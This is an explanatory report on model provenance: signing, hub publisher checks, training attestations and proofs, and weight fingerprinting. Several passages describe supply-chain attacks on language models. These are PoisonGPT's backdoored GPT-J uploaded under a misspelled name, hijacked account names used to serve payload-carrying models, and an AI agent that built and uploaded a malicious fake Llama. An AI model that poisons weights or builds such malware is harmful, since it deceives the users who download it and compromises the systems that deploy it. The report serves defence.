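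IBM signs some of its Granite models with Sigstore. It describes the feature as experimental and aimed at "security-conscious users", and warns that later versions may not be compatible. To check a model, the user runs a command containing the signer's email address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the web address of IBM's login service. Few people who download a chatbot will do this, but it gives better evidence than a tick on a web page because the user's own computer checks that the signature came from a named signer.

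It is unclear whether Kaggle signs everything it hosts. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says its partners "integrated" the format into NGC and Kaggle, but the same page calls the Kaggle work an experiment and describes a prototype. The work is still evidence that a hub can sign uploads automatically.

The prototype adds almost no work for the uploader, who uploads a model with the usual tools. The hub then obtains a short-lived certificate in the name of the uploader's hub account, signs the files and displays the result. Only people with permission to publish for an organisation can sign in its name.

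However, when a hub signs for its users, they have to trust the hub. If someone alters a file before the hub signs it, the altered file gets a valid signature. An intruder who takes over the hub's login system could obtain certificates for any account, although they would leave entries in the public log. CoSAI's argument that signing "completely" removes the risk of a hub altering a model is true only if the publisher signs before uploading and users check the signature against an identity that the hub doesn't control.

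After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). There is no particular reason to doubt this, but most users could not confirm it. If the original publisher had signed a model on its own computers, a user could have checked their copy without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

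Beyond these cases, interest in signing far exceeds its use. Maruseac and colleagues thank people at Intel, Meta and Microsoft for help with the format, but that doesn't mean these companies sign their models. Red Hat's post mentions integration with Hugging Face only as something for the future. In October 2025, the tool's developers still labelled it "alpha", an early version.

### Do Trusted Publishers leave a record that others can check?

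Hugging Face's Trusted Publishers feature lets automated build systems upload models. It uses some of the same technology as Sigstore, but Hugging Face's announcement of 8 June, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), doesn't mention signing models.

Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how the owner of a model repository can allow an outside build job to publish there, for instance the workflow publish.yml on the main branch of a certain GitHub repository. When the job runs, GitHub issues a signed token that describes the job. The Hub checks the signature and compares the description with the owner's settings. If they match exactly, the Hub gives the job an access token that works for one hour and for that repository only.

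This improves security. A developer's ordinary access token stays valid until someone revokes it, so a thief may be able to use it for months. A thief who steals the temporary token can use it for an hour at most, and can't change the owner's other models with it.

The feature also gives visitors more information about where an upload came from than an account name does. The Hub attributes the upload to a system user and adds a reference to the job and the service that issued its token.

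But the record isn't a signature on the model. Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe a signed list of file hashes, a certificate that users can download, or an entry in a public log. The token proves to Hugging Face which job is requesting the upload, but it doesn't cover the contents of the files. An outsider therefore has to trust Hugging Face about which job uploaded them. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, likewise defines Trusted Publishers in general as an authentication method.

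Trusted Publishers authenticates uploads and labels them, but others can't verify the label independently. Sigstore already accepts GitHub workflows as signers, so the job that uploads a model could first sign it and add model.sig to the repository. Hugging Face would then only need to check the signature and show the signer's name.

Even then, an impostor could set up a GitHub repository and name it as the trusted publisher for a fake model. The Hub would correctly confirm that the upload came from the impostor's workflow.

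### Fake names and copied model cards

A signature shows which account or key signed the files. A verified name means the hub has checked that a publisher's account belongs to the organisation it appears to represent. Several real cases show when each would have warned a user.

A verified publisher name would have been a useful check against the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI's real model was at openai/privacy-filter, while the fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the fake's copied model card kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The page's popularity was also poor evidence that it was real, because 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked it had names that fit one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three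 digits.

A signature alone wouldn't have helped here. The attackers could have signed their files with a throwaway Google account, and a badge that only read "Signed" would have made the fake look more official. Checking for OpenAI's signature would have revealed the fake, but a user who thought to check would probably have noticed the wrong account name too.

A verified name has to be visible wherever visitors first see a model, including the trending list. The fake was at the top of that list, so many visitors would have seen it there first and may never have compared it with OpenAI's page. The hub should also show which name it has verified, not just a tick, because attackers can register a web domain for an invented organisation and truthfully prove that they own it. "Verified owner of openai.com" would be much harder to fake. The hub could also warn visitors when an unverified account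 copies a verified account's model card.

*PoisonGPT* (2023) demonstrated a similar trick. Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to give false information on one topic while performing normally on others. When asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. According to the AI Incident Database, they uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

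A verified name would also have helped, because a hub's software can spot a missing letter that a person overlooks. A signature would have worked if EleutherAI had signed its models and the user had checked that the signature was EleutherAI's. A check of weight lineage would have falsely reassured the user, because the altered model really did descend from GPT-J-6B. If Mithril had openly published the altered model as its own improved version, a check of the publisher's name would have passed even though the model still gave the false moon-landing answer.

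### When a trusted name gets a new owner

A verified name is less useful when software downloads the model, because the software doesn't check badges. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) investigated this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old account name. The new owner could upload a different model to the old address, and programs that still used the address would download it.

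A transfer makes this attack harder to notice. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs continue to work. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, a model the attacker uploads at the old address takes priority over the redirect. The programs' users see no interruption, whereas without the transfer, downloads would have failed between the deletion and the attacker's upload.

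The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that still offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names on Hugging Face, uploaded a test model with a hidden payload and had the service deploy it. The payload gave them access to the part of the system where the model ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that used names an attacker could claim.

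A signature would have caught this if the program had recorded who signed the original model and rejected any model without that signer's signature. An attacker who takes over the name on Hugging Face doesn't gain the old organisation's private key or Google account.

But this depends on how the signature identifies the signer. In the Kaggle prototype, the certificate refers to the uploader's account on the hub. If a hub's certificates identified accounts by name and the hub let people reuse names, a name's new owner could obtain a valid certificate for it, and the check would pass. A hub that signs for its users should therefore either never reissue a name or put a permanent account number in the certificate.

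Saraf and Balassiano recommend a simpler protection that works without signatures. A program can request a specific commit of the model, using an identifier that depends on the commit's contents, instead of loading whatever is now at the address. The attacker's replacement will have a different identifier, so the program won't load it. This checks whether the files have changed but not who published them, and it only works if the user picked a good version. The program also won't receive updates, including security fixes, until someone changes the identifier.

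After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose original account had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. That helps with abandoned names on Google's service, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the wider risk remained.

### An AI agent's fake Llama

In the most recent case, neither a signature nor a verified name would have given a clear warning. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog on an account that published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned on 24 November. About five hours later the account, since renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, most of them tests. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and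 uploaded the fake llama model, though nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The account looked like it belonged to an ordinary user, not Meta or Mistral, who had adapted a well-known model, as a great many honest people do. The agent could have validly signed its files with any account it controlled. Users would have seen no verified name, but most hobbyists' models don't have one either.

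Signatures could have helped a little after the first discovery. If both models had carried the same signer's identity, a user would have recognised the publisher despite the change of account name. This is a weak defence, because an agent that can open accounts automatically can use a new one each time. Hugging Face presumably doesn't need signatures to link the two models, since the account kept the same internal number when its name changed.

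A check of weight lineage, on the other hand, would have exposed both models at once. The files in the fake Llama were malicious code and the fake Mistral had no weights, so there was nothing to compare with the originals. The false claim was about what the files were, and testing it required examining them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI describes signing as a way for a publisher to make claims about a model. A claim might be that a file has a certain hash, that the publisher made the model by a certain process, or that the model achieved a certain score on a test. Each claim is that something is true of the model, "as attested by identity A". The signature lets users verify that A made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but they still have to decide whether to believe A.

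This hardly matters for a simple integrity claim, because the publisher decides which files to release and the hashes identify them. For a test score, however, the user has to trust that the publisher ran the test honestly. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied. That gives large companies a reason to be careful, since they have reputations to lose, but it does much less to deter someone who can open a new account.

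CoSAI also states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A company can sign a bad model, or one with a backdoor it doesn't know about. The first users would get no warning from the signature, but it can later help investigators establish which files the company released and find other copies of them.

A valid signature also isn't evidence of which model the weights were derived from. If the manifest includes the model card, the signature covers the card's base_model field, even if the publisher falsely names Llama there. Users can then prove that the publisher made the claim, which may matter in a dispute, but they can't tell from the signature that it is false.

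CoSAI proposes that developers eventually link signatures, so that the signed record of a derived model refers to the signed record of its base model. An honest firm that fine-tuned a Qwen model could then point to the exact Qwen files it started from, and if Alibaba had signed those files, the firm's customers could check that Alibaba released them. But customers would still have to take the firm's word that it used those files, and a firm that wanted to hide its base model could leave the link out.

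## Records and proofs of how a model was trained

To catch a firm that lies about its base model, a customer needs evidence about the training. The weakest form is a list of the model's ingredients, signed by the firm. The firm can also train on secure hardware that signs a record of which program ran on which files. The strongest form is a proof that outsiders can check, either by re-running parts of the training or by verifying the proof mathematically.

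### Signed statements and bills of materials

Software companies already keep signed records of how they make their products. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the main formats. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and an AI bill of materials does the same for a model, including the software it depends on. SLSA, a framework from OpenSSF, covers the process that produced a file. With in-toto, a project's owner lists the steps in order and who should carry out each one, and users check the signed records against that plan.

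CoSAI recommends signed statements of this kind for models, but the OMS signing tool didn't yet support them in September 2025.

The most concrete instructions come from C2PA, a coalition that began its standard for labelling photos and videos in response to deepfakes. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a fine-tuned model as having two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The model's record gives a hash and web address for each. An adapter has the same two ingredients. C2PA also suggests a separate record for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since.

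These statements require almost no resources to make and work for models of any size, because they contain only hashes and short descriptions. But the customer has to trust the signer about what happened between the inputs and the output.

### A fine-tune with linked hashes

Suppose the developer at the customer-service firm wants to document their model this way, and Alibaba has signed the base model. In this toy version, each file again contains a single character, and each hash is the first eight digits of the real SHA-256 value.

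| Signer | What the statement claims | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | We released this base model | none | 4b227777… |
| The firm's data team | We removed customers' names from these conversations | ef2d127d… | e7f6c011… |
| The developer | I fine-tuned the base model on the cleaned conversations | 4b227777…, e7f6c011… | 7902699b… |

A customer can check the three signatures and confirm that the developer's two inputs match the outputs of the other two statements. The customer can also hash the downloaded model and compare it with 7902699b. If everything matches, the statements fit together and nobody has changed them since. They could still be false in at least four ways:

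- The developer started from a different model, perhaps one with a stricter licence, and copied Alibaba's public hash into the statement.
- The developer also trained on Claude's outputs and left that file off the list.
- The data team never removed the names. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show whether the description of it is true.
- The developer fine-tuned the model as described, then added a backdoor before computing the output hash.

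The customer probably can't inspect the conversations either, since they are confidential. But in a later dispute, an auditor who demands the dataset can use the hash to tell if the firm hands over a different one.

Software that checks only a record's format won't find any of these problems. C2PA's own sample record gives the same hash for a model's architecture file, its weights and its training data. The repeated hash is presumably a placeholder, but only someone who fetched the files and hashed them would notice.

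### Attestations from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware measures the software loaded there and signs the result. A remote customer can then check that the expected program ran without changes by the machine's operator.

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, applies this to machine learning. It runs a training job inside the isolated environment and hashes every file that enters or leaves. When the job ends, Atlas uses a key generated in that environment to sign a record of the files and the system. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can follow the chain back through earlier jobs. The records go into a public log based on Sigstore's.

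This would catch most of the lies in the example. The record would contain the hash of the parent model the developer actually loaded, and a separate entry for the file of Claude's outputs. The developer also couldn't edit the weights before the software hashed them.

But someone has to read the training program, because an attestation that a particular program ran is just as valid if one line of that program plants a backdoor. The attestation also can't show where the customer conversations came from or whether the firm had permission to use them.

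The customer now relies on the chip's maker more than on the developer. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the log and the verification service is honest, and they leave out physical attacks on the hardware. That is reasonable for a large cloud provider, but less so for a developer who owns the machine and has a motive to cheat.

A more practical gap is that Atlas doesn't fully protect work on the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. Atlas uses Intel's TDX, which protects work on the main processor. It can also secure the transfer of data to a GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues look to newer GPUs with their own protection for fuller coverage.

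A developer could avoid the GPU, but this is very slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model entirely inside a trusted environment, which took 211 seconds instead of 7. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an experiment on models like Llama 2 in which the protection added less than 10% overhead. The two results probably don't conflict, because the Llama experiment seems to have compared a protected processor with an unprotected one, while Jin and colleagues' unprotected run used GPUs.

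### Re-running parts of the training

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's state at intervals during training. A checker loads some of these states, repeats the steps that followed and compares the results with the developer's. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed related tools for checking which data a developer had trained on.

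Rounding makes the comparison harder. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split them differently, so repeating the same training honestly on a different GPU can produce slightly different weights.

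The checker therefore has to accept near matches, which a cheat can exploit. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that small changes, each within the tolerance, can add up over many steps. It cites *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a 2023 analysis that Jia co-wrote.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a tolerance. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in the same order on every machine, and used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from scratch. They published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps, and the saved model after every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that its hash matches the published one.

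Few people will check the whole run, because a single H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, would need about 2.4 years at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured. They propose dividing the work among many volunteers, which could work if enough take part. But until someone has checked every step, their statement that the final hash "definitively proves" how they trained the model is too strong. The check also depends on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library.

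Checking a random sample takes much less computation. In Xia and colleagues' system, a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a hashed record of every step and saves the full training state at intervals. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after the provider has sealed these records, because a provider who knew the choice in advance could do just those steps honestly.

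Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had planted three frauds. The auditor's software picked ten steps at random to check. The first seven passed. For the eighth, step 35, the provider had reported an update of size zero, but replaying the step gave about 0.085, so the software rejected the run.

The weakness of sampling is a small, well-placed fraud. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false step is

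1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 41% if ten steps are false, but only 5% if one is. One may be enough, since a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues note.

An auditor can catch a particular fraud more often by checking the parts of training where it would show up. Jin and colleagues divide training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. For an attack that poisons 10% of the training examples, they calculate that checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time, while checking only 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would catch it 98% of the time.

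Replaying a step normally requires seeing the weights and the training data, which the customer-service firm may not allow. Jin and colleagues instead replay the chosen blocks inside a trusted environment on the provider's premises, which reports only whether the blocks passed. The blocks are small enough to fit in the environment's limited memory, and the original training can run on ordinary GPUs, but the customer has to trust the hardware again.

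### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a checker that they did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. With one, the developer in the example could prove that fine-tuning Qwen on a certain dataset produced the published weights, while keeping the customer conversations secret.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for LoRA, a popular method of training adapters. The software first produces commitments, short values that fix the weights, data and intermediate results without revealing them. It then turns the matrix arithmetic into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker tests them at a point chosen at random from roughly 2²⁵⁴, a false claim has practically no chance of passing. Exponentials and other functions that go beyond addition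 and multiplication are harder to express as polynomials, so for these the software proves that each input and output appear together in a public table of correct values.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine the proofs of individual steps into one proof for the whole fine-tune, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. They also tie it to a committed list of data sources and licences. Such a proof would expose a false claim about the parent model or a batch of data from outside the list, but not a false licence on the list, because it doesn't check those entries.

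The customer no longer needs to trust the developer, an auditor or a chip maker about the computation, only the cryptography and the software that implements it. But the proof takes a long time to make. Liao and colleagues' software needed about 13 minutes to prove one training step on a single example for the slowest of their 13-billion-parameter models, and most of that time went to computing the commitments. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 examples would take about three months on one GPU.

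Adapters are easier than whole networks because most of the weights stay fixed. For training a whole network, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, a small image model.

Liang and colleagues' own method proves only how the finished model performs, although their paper's title uses the phrase "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then picks the test questions, and the developer proves what score the weights achieve. This would be a good way to back up a signed test score, but it isn't evidence of origin, since someone who had stolen the weights could produce the same proof.

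### Costs and model sizes

| Method | What the customer relies on | Extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The signer's honesty | Almost none | No practical limit |
| Hardware attestation (Spoczynski and colleagues) | The chip, the log and the verification service | Under 8% more training time | Base models of about 2 billion parameters |
| Sampled replay in secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | The chip and the choice of sample | 11–36% more training time for language models, plus 130–300 GB of storage per 2,048 examples | 14 billion |
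| Sampled replay by an auditor (Xia and colleagues) | The auditor and the choice of sample | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone |
| Public replay of every step (Donaghy and colleagues) | Gensyn's library and enough volunteers | About five times the cost of ordinary training | 1.6 billion, trained from scratch |
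| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | The cryptography | About 5 to 13 minutes per example and step | 13 billion, adapters only |

None of the stronger methods in the table has worked on a model above 14 billion parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. Researchers have tested four of the five only on fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than training from scratch.

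The one full training run shows how much performance a developer would give up. Because of the cost, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Their model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. A company that competes on quality is unlikely to accept this loss voluntarily. Hardware attestation looks like the most realistic of the stronger options for large developers, provided the protection covers their GPUs.

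### Why records can't cover the models already online

The stronger methods require preparation before or during training. Secure hardware can only attest to a job that ran on it, replaying the training requires states saved along the way, and a zero-knowledge proof requires the intermediate results. Most developers who uploaded a model to Hugging Face presumably kept few of these records.

Even a developer who kept all the code and data usually couldn't prove much by training the model again. Without software like Gensyn's, the second run would probably produce different weights, and a checker couldn't easily tell whether the difference came from rounding or from a false claim about the training.

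Developers could still sign statements about their old models, but a signed claim would be no better supported than the one on the model card. Many uploaders have probably also lost interest in their models or forgotten the details.

Some simple conversions are an exception, because other people can repeat them with little compute. If an uploader names the parent, the quantization tool and its exact settings, a checker can often redo the conversion and compare the hashes. The same goes for a simple merge of two models, which needs only one addition per weight, so the order of the sum doesn't matter. This also works for old uploads if the uploader recorded the steps.

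The gap also affects new models. If the customer-service firm uses Atlas while fine-tuning an undocumented base model, the record will cover the fine-tuning but will contain only a hash of the base model. Records of a model's full training history will become common only after developers replace today's popular base models with documented ones.

A developer who wants to hide a model's parent can upload the model without a training record, as most honest uploaders do. To test where such a model came from, a hub has to examine the model itself.

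## Fingerprints: testing whether one model descends from another

Even without a training record, a hub has the model's weights, which usually still resemble the base model's. A fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights or outputs that someone can compare with the same measurement of a possible parent. It needs no preparation before or during training, so it also works on models that are already online.

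### Why weights keep traces of their base

To train a model from scratch, a developer fills the network with random numbers, called weights, and training then adjusts them. A vast number of different sets of weights work about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends heavily on the random start. This is partly because the units in a layer (small calculations that run side by side) are interchangeable. Swapping two units along with the weights attached to them doesn't change the model's outputs, so no unit has a fixed job before training begins.

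Training two models on the same data doesn't make their weights similar. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the weights still looked like those of unrelated models.

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only a little. Even long further training leaves clear traces of the original weights. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 received, and Zhu and colleagues' tests still linked the two beyond reasonable doubt.

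Independently trained models share some patterns, so a good fingerprint has to measure what is specific to one training run. Thakur and Khoury (2026) found in *Training Leaves Traces* that training tends to give certain products of weight matrices a similar overall form in every model of the usual design. In small language models they had trained separately, this produced a similarity of 0.027 on a scale where identical models score 1. After they subtracted the common pattern, the similarity fell to 0.0015.

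### Measuring similarity with a cosine

The simplest comparison puts the weights of each model into a long list and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For lists *a* and *b* with *n* weights each,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), where ‖*a*‖ = √(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²).

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

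Suppose a base model has just three weights, (3, −1, 2). A fine-tuned version with weights (3.1, −1, 1.9) has a cosine of 0.999 with it, while an unrelated model with weights (−1, 2, 3) has a cosine of 0.07. With so few weights, two unrelated models could also have a high cosine by chance. But if the weights are random numbers centred on zero, the cosine between two unrelated models with *n* weights each is typically about 1/√*n* in size, or roughly 0.001 for half a million weights.

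Real models behave much like this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a copy compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

Cosine similarity is less reliable when a model has been heavily modified. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of only 0.51 between Llama 2 and Llemma, and zero between Llama 2 and a smaller version that other researchers made by pruning it. Most practical tools therefore combine several measurements.

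### How modelDNA examines a model

modelDNA is a free program that takes a model's address on Hugging Face and looks for its base among 37 well-known foundation models. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent researchers, released it in July 2026.

modelDNA downloads only part of a model. The header of a safetensors file gives the position of every weight matrix, and Hugging Face lets software request any range of bytes, so the program reads the header, chooses the pieces it needs and fetches them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the download is 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection.

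The program takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. It calculates their random-looking positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, not from its contents, so samples from any two models of the same shape line up weight by weight. For GGUF files, it first converts the sampled weights back to ordinary numbers and reverses a reordering introduced by the conversion to GGUF.

modelDNA then computes four signals. Two of them involve the main parts of a layer, which are attention (where the model combines information from different words) and the feed-forward part (where it processes each word's information separately).

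| Signal | What modelDNA measures | Changes it usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How widely the weights vary in each attention and feed-forward matrix, from the first layer to the last | Fine-tuning and long further training |
| Short vectors | Small lists of scaling factors and offsets, which the program reads in full | Heavy training |
| Direct samples | The cosine between weights at the same positions | Ordinary fine-tuning |
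| Spectra | The 32 largest singular values of sampled matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions | Reordering or rotating the weights |

Each signal is a number that rises with similarity. The program combines the four numbers, *s*₁ to *s*₄, into a probability of descent:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄)).

Bin Adil and Aamir chose the constants *b* and *w*₁ to *w*₄ by fitting the formula to artificial pairs of models whose relationship they knew. They didn't allow any *w* to be negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability.

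When the program can't compute a signal, for instance because two matrices have different shapes, it fills in the average value for unrelated models. In practice this makes a match harder to reach, although Bin Adil and Aamir say it keeps a missing signal from counting as evidence either way. The bias is sensible given that they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

If *p* is at least 0.90, modelDNA reports a match and indicates whether the model looks like a copy, a compressed copy, a fine-tune or something more heavily trained. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the evidence is suggestive. If two bases from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B can, it does not pick one. It flags an uploader's claim as inconsistent only if the claim is explicit and the weights strongly contradict it, so an empty base_model field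 never triggers a warning.

### How well it did

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on real models whose makers had documented the base in technical reports, release notes or similar sources. They couldn't rely on the base_model field, since that is what the program is meant to check.

The main test used 13 derived models, including ordinary fine-tunes, official chat versions and models with long further training. For each, the program picked the right parent from eight candidates. It also made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs at the 0.90 threshold. The lowest score for a true pair was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660.

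This is a good result, though 107 pairs are too few to reveal a rare error. Bin Adil and Aamir overstate it slightly when they say the uncertain range between 0.50 and 0.90 was empty, because the unrelated pair at 0.660 falls inside it. They also left out pairs such as a fine-tune of Mistral 0.1 compared with Mistral 0.3, because those models are related. The test therefore shows that the program can find the right family, but is weaker evidence that it can find the right member of that family.

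The program was also less reliable at describing how a model had changed. It classified one light fine-tune of Llama 2 as a compressed copy, because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity to the originals was still 0.9998. Strong compression can look the same as a light fine-tune, since rounding weights to 4 bits changes them by a similar amount.

### Working out the recipe of a merged model

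Merging methods mostly take weighted averages, so the sampled weights of a merged model are roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples. modelDNA uses this to estimate how much each parent contributed.

Suppose someone merges two fine-tunes, A and B, of the same base. Let *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the samples from the base, A and B, and let *y* be the sample from the merged model. Then

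*y* ≈ α₀*x*₀ + α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂, with α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1.

The shares in an average always add up to one. So do the shares in "task arithmetic", a popular method that adds scaled changes to the base. Its formula is *x*₀ + λ₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + λ₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀). Collecting the terms gives the base a share of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ and the other two models shares of λ₁ and λ₂.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that fitting the shares directly produces mostly noise, because A and B differ so little from the base that all three samples point in nearly the same direction. They therefore replace α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ and subtract *x*₀ from both sides:

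*y* − *x*₀ ≈ α₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + α₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀).

Only the changes from the base remain, and separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in very different directions. Write *e* for *y* − *x*₀, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the two changes on the right. Least squares picks the shares that make ‖*e* − α₁*d*₁ − α₂*d*₂‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative for each share to zero gives

α₁(*d*₁·*d*₁) + α₂(*d*₁·*d*₂) = *e*·*d*₁

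α₁(*d*₁·*d*₂) + α₂(*d*₂·*d*₂) = *e*·*d*₂,

where the dot means multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results. If the changes are at right angles, *d*₁·*d*₂ is zero and each share is simply α₁ = (*e*·*d*₁)/(*d*₁·*d*₁) and α₂ = (*e*·*d*₂)/(*d*₂·*d*₂).

Suppose each model has only three weights. The base is (10, 10, 10), A is (11, 10, 10) and B is (10, 12, 10). The cosine between A and B is 0.993, so they look almost identical. A merge of 70% A and 30% B gives (10.7, 10.6, 10). Subtracting the base from the merge, A and B gives *e* = (0.7, 0.6, 0), *d*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *d*₂ = (0, 2, 0). So α₁ = 0.7/1 = 0.7, α₂ = 1.2/4 = 0.3, and the base's share is zero.

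Real merges are noisier, but the method still works well when the right parents are on the list. The maker of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and modelDNA recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker varied the proportions from layer to layer, the recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention matrices and 0.970 in the feed-forward matrices.

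The program nevertheless labelled Monarch ambiguous. It calls a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The figure was 78% for NeuralPipe but only 22% for Monarch, partly because Monarch's merging method discards some of the changes at random. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little. So modelDNA estimated Monarch's recipe almost correctly but couldn't confirm that the model was a merge.

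Someone also has to supply the list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a further-trained version of Monarch, and the program correctly gave Monarch a share of 100% when it was on the list. When the list contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch, the program gave one of them 44%, which could be mistaken for part of the model's recipe.

A hub could still use this to check merges whose uploaders name the parents. It would also show how much each parent contributed, which Cisco's Constitution doesn't account for.

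### Cisco's two-stage tool

Cisco offers a similar open-source program, the Model Provenance Kit, with fingerprints of about 150 base models. It can compare two models or search those fingerprints for a model's closest relatives.

In the first stage, the program compares the models' configurations and other metadata without loading any weights. Cisco says the program can confidently classify models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. That rule is strange, because Cisco says in the same announcement that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. Cisco also reports that the program correctly classified Llama 2 and its independently trained lookalike OpenLLaMA as unrelated, so the first stage presumably passes at least some such pairs on to the second. A hub should never show a match that depends on the first stage alone.

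The second stage compares weights in five ways, using the geometry of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token), the sizes of those embeddings, the small normalisation layers, the distribution of weight sizes across the network's depth, and the cosine of sampled weights. The program also compares the tokenizers, which split text into tokens, but leaves the result out of the score because two models can use the same tokenizer without one descending from the other, as StableLM and Pythia do.

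When Cisco's program can't compute a signal, it leaves that signal out and uses the others. modelDNA instead fills in a value typical of unrelated models, which makes it less likely to report that two models are related when the evidence is incomplete.

Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs, about half of them related, and it got four wrong (3.6%). All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary. Cisco chose the pairs to include difficult cases, so this error rate isn't directly comparable with modelDNA's perfect score on a different set.

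### Exact p-values

Both programs need a threshold that someone has chosen by looking at examples. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the two models had started from independent random weights.

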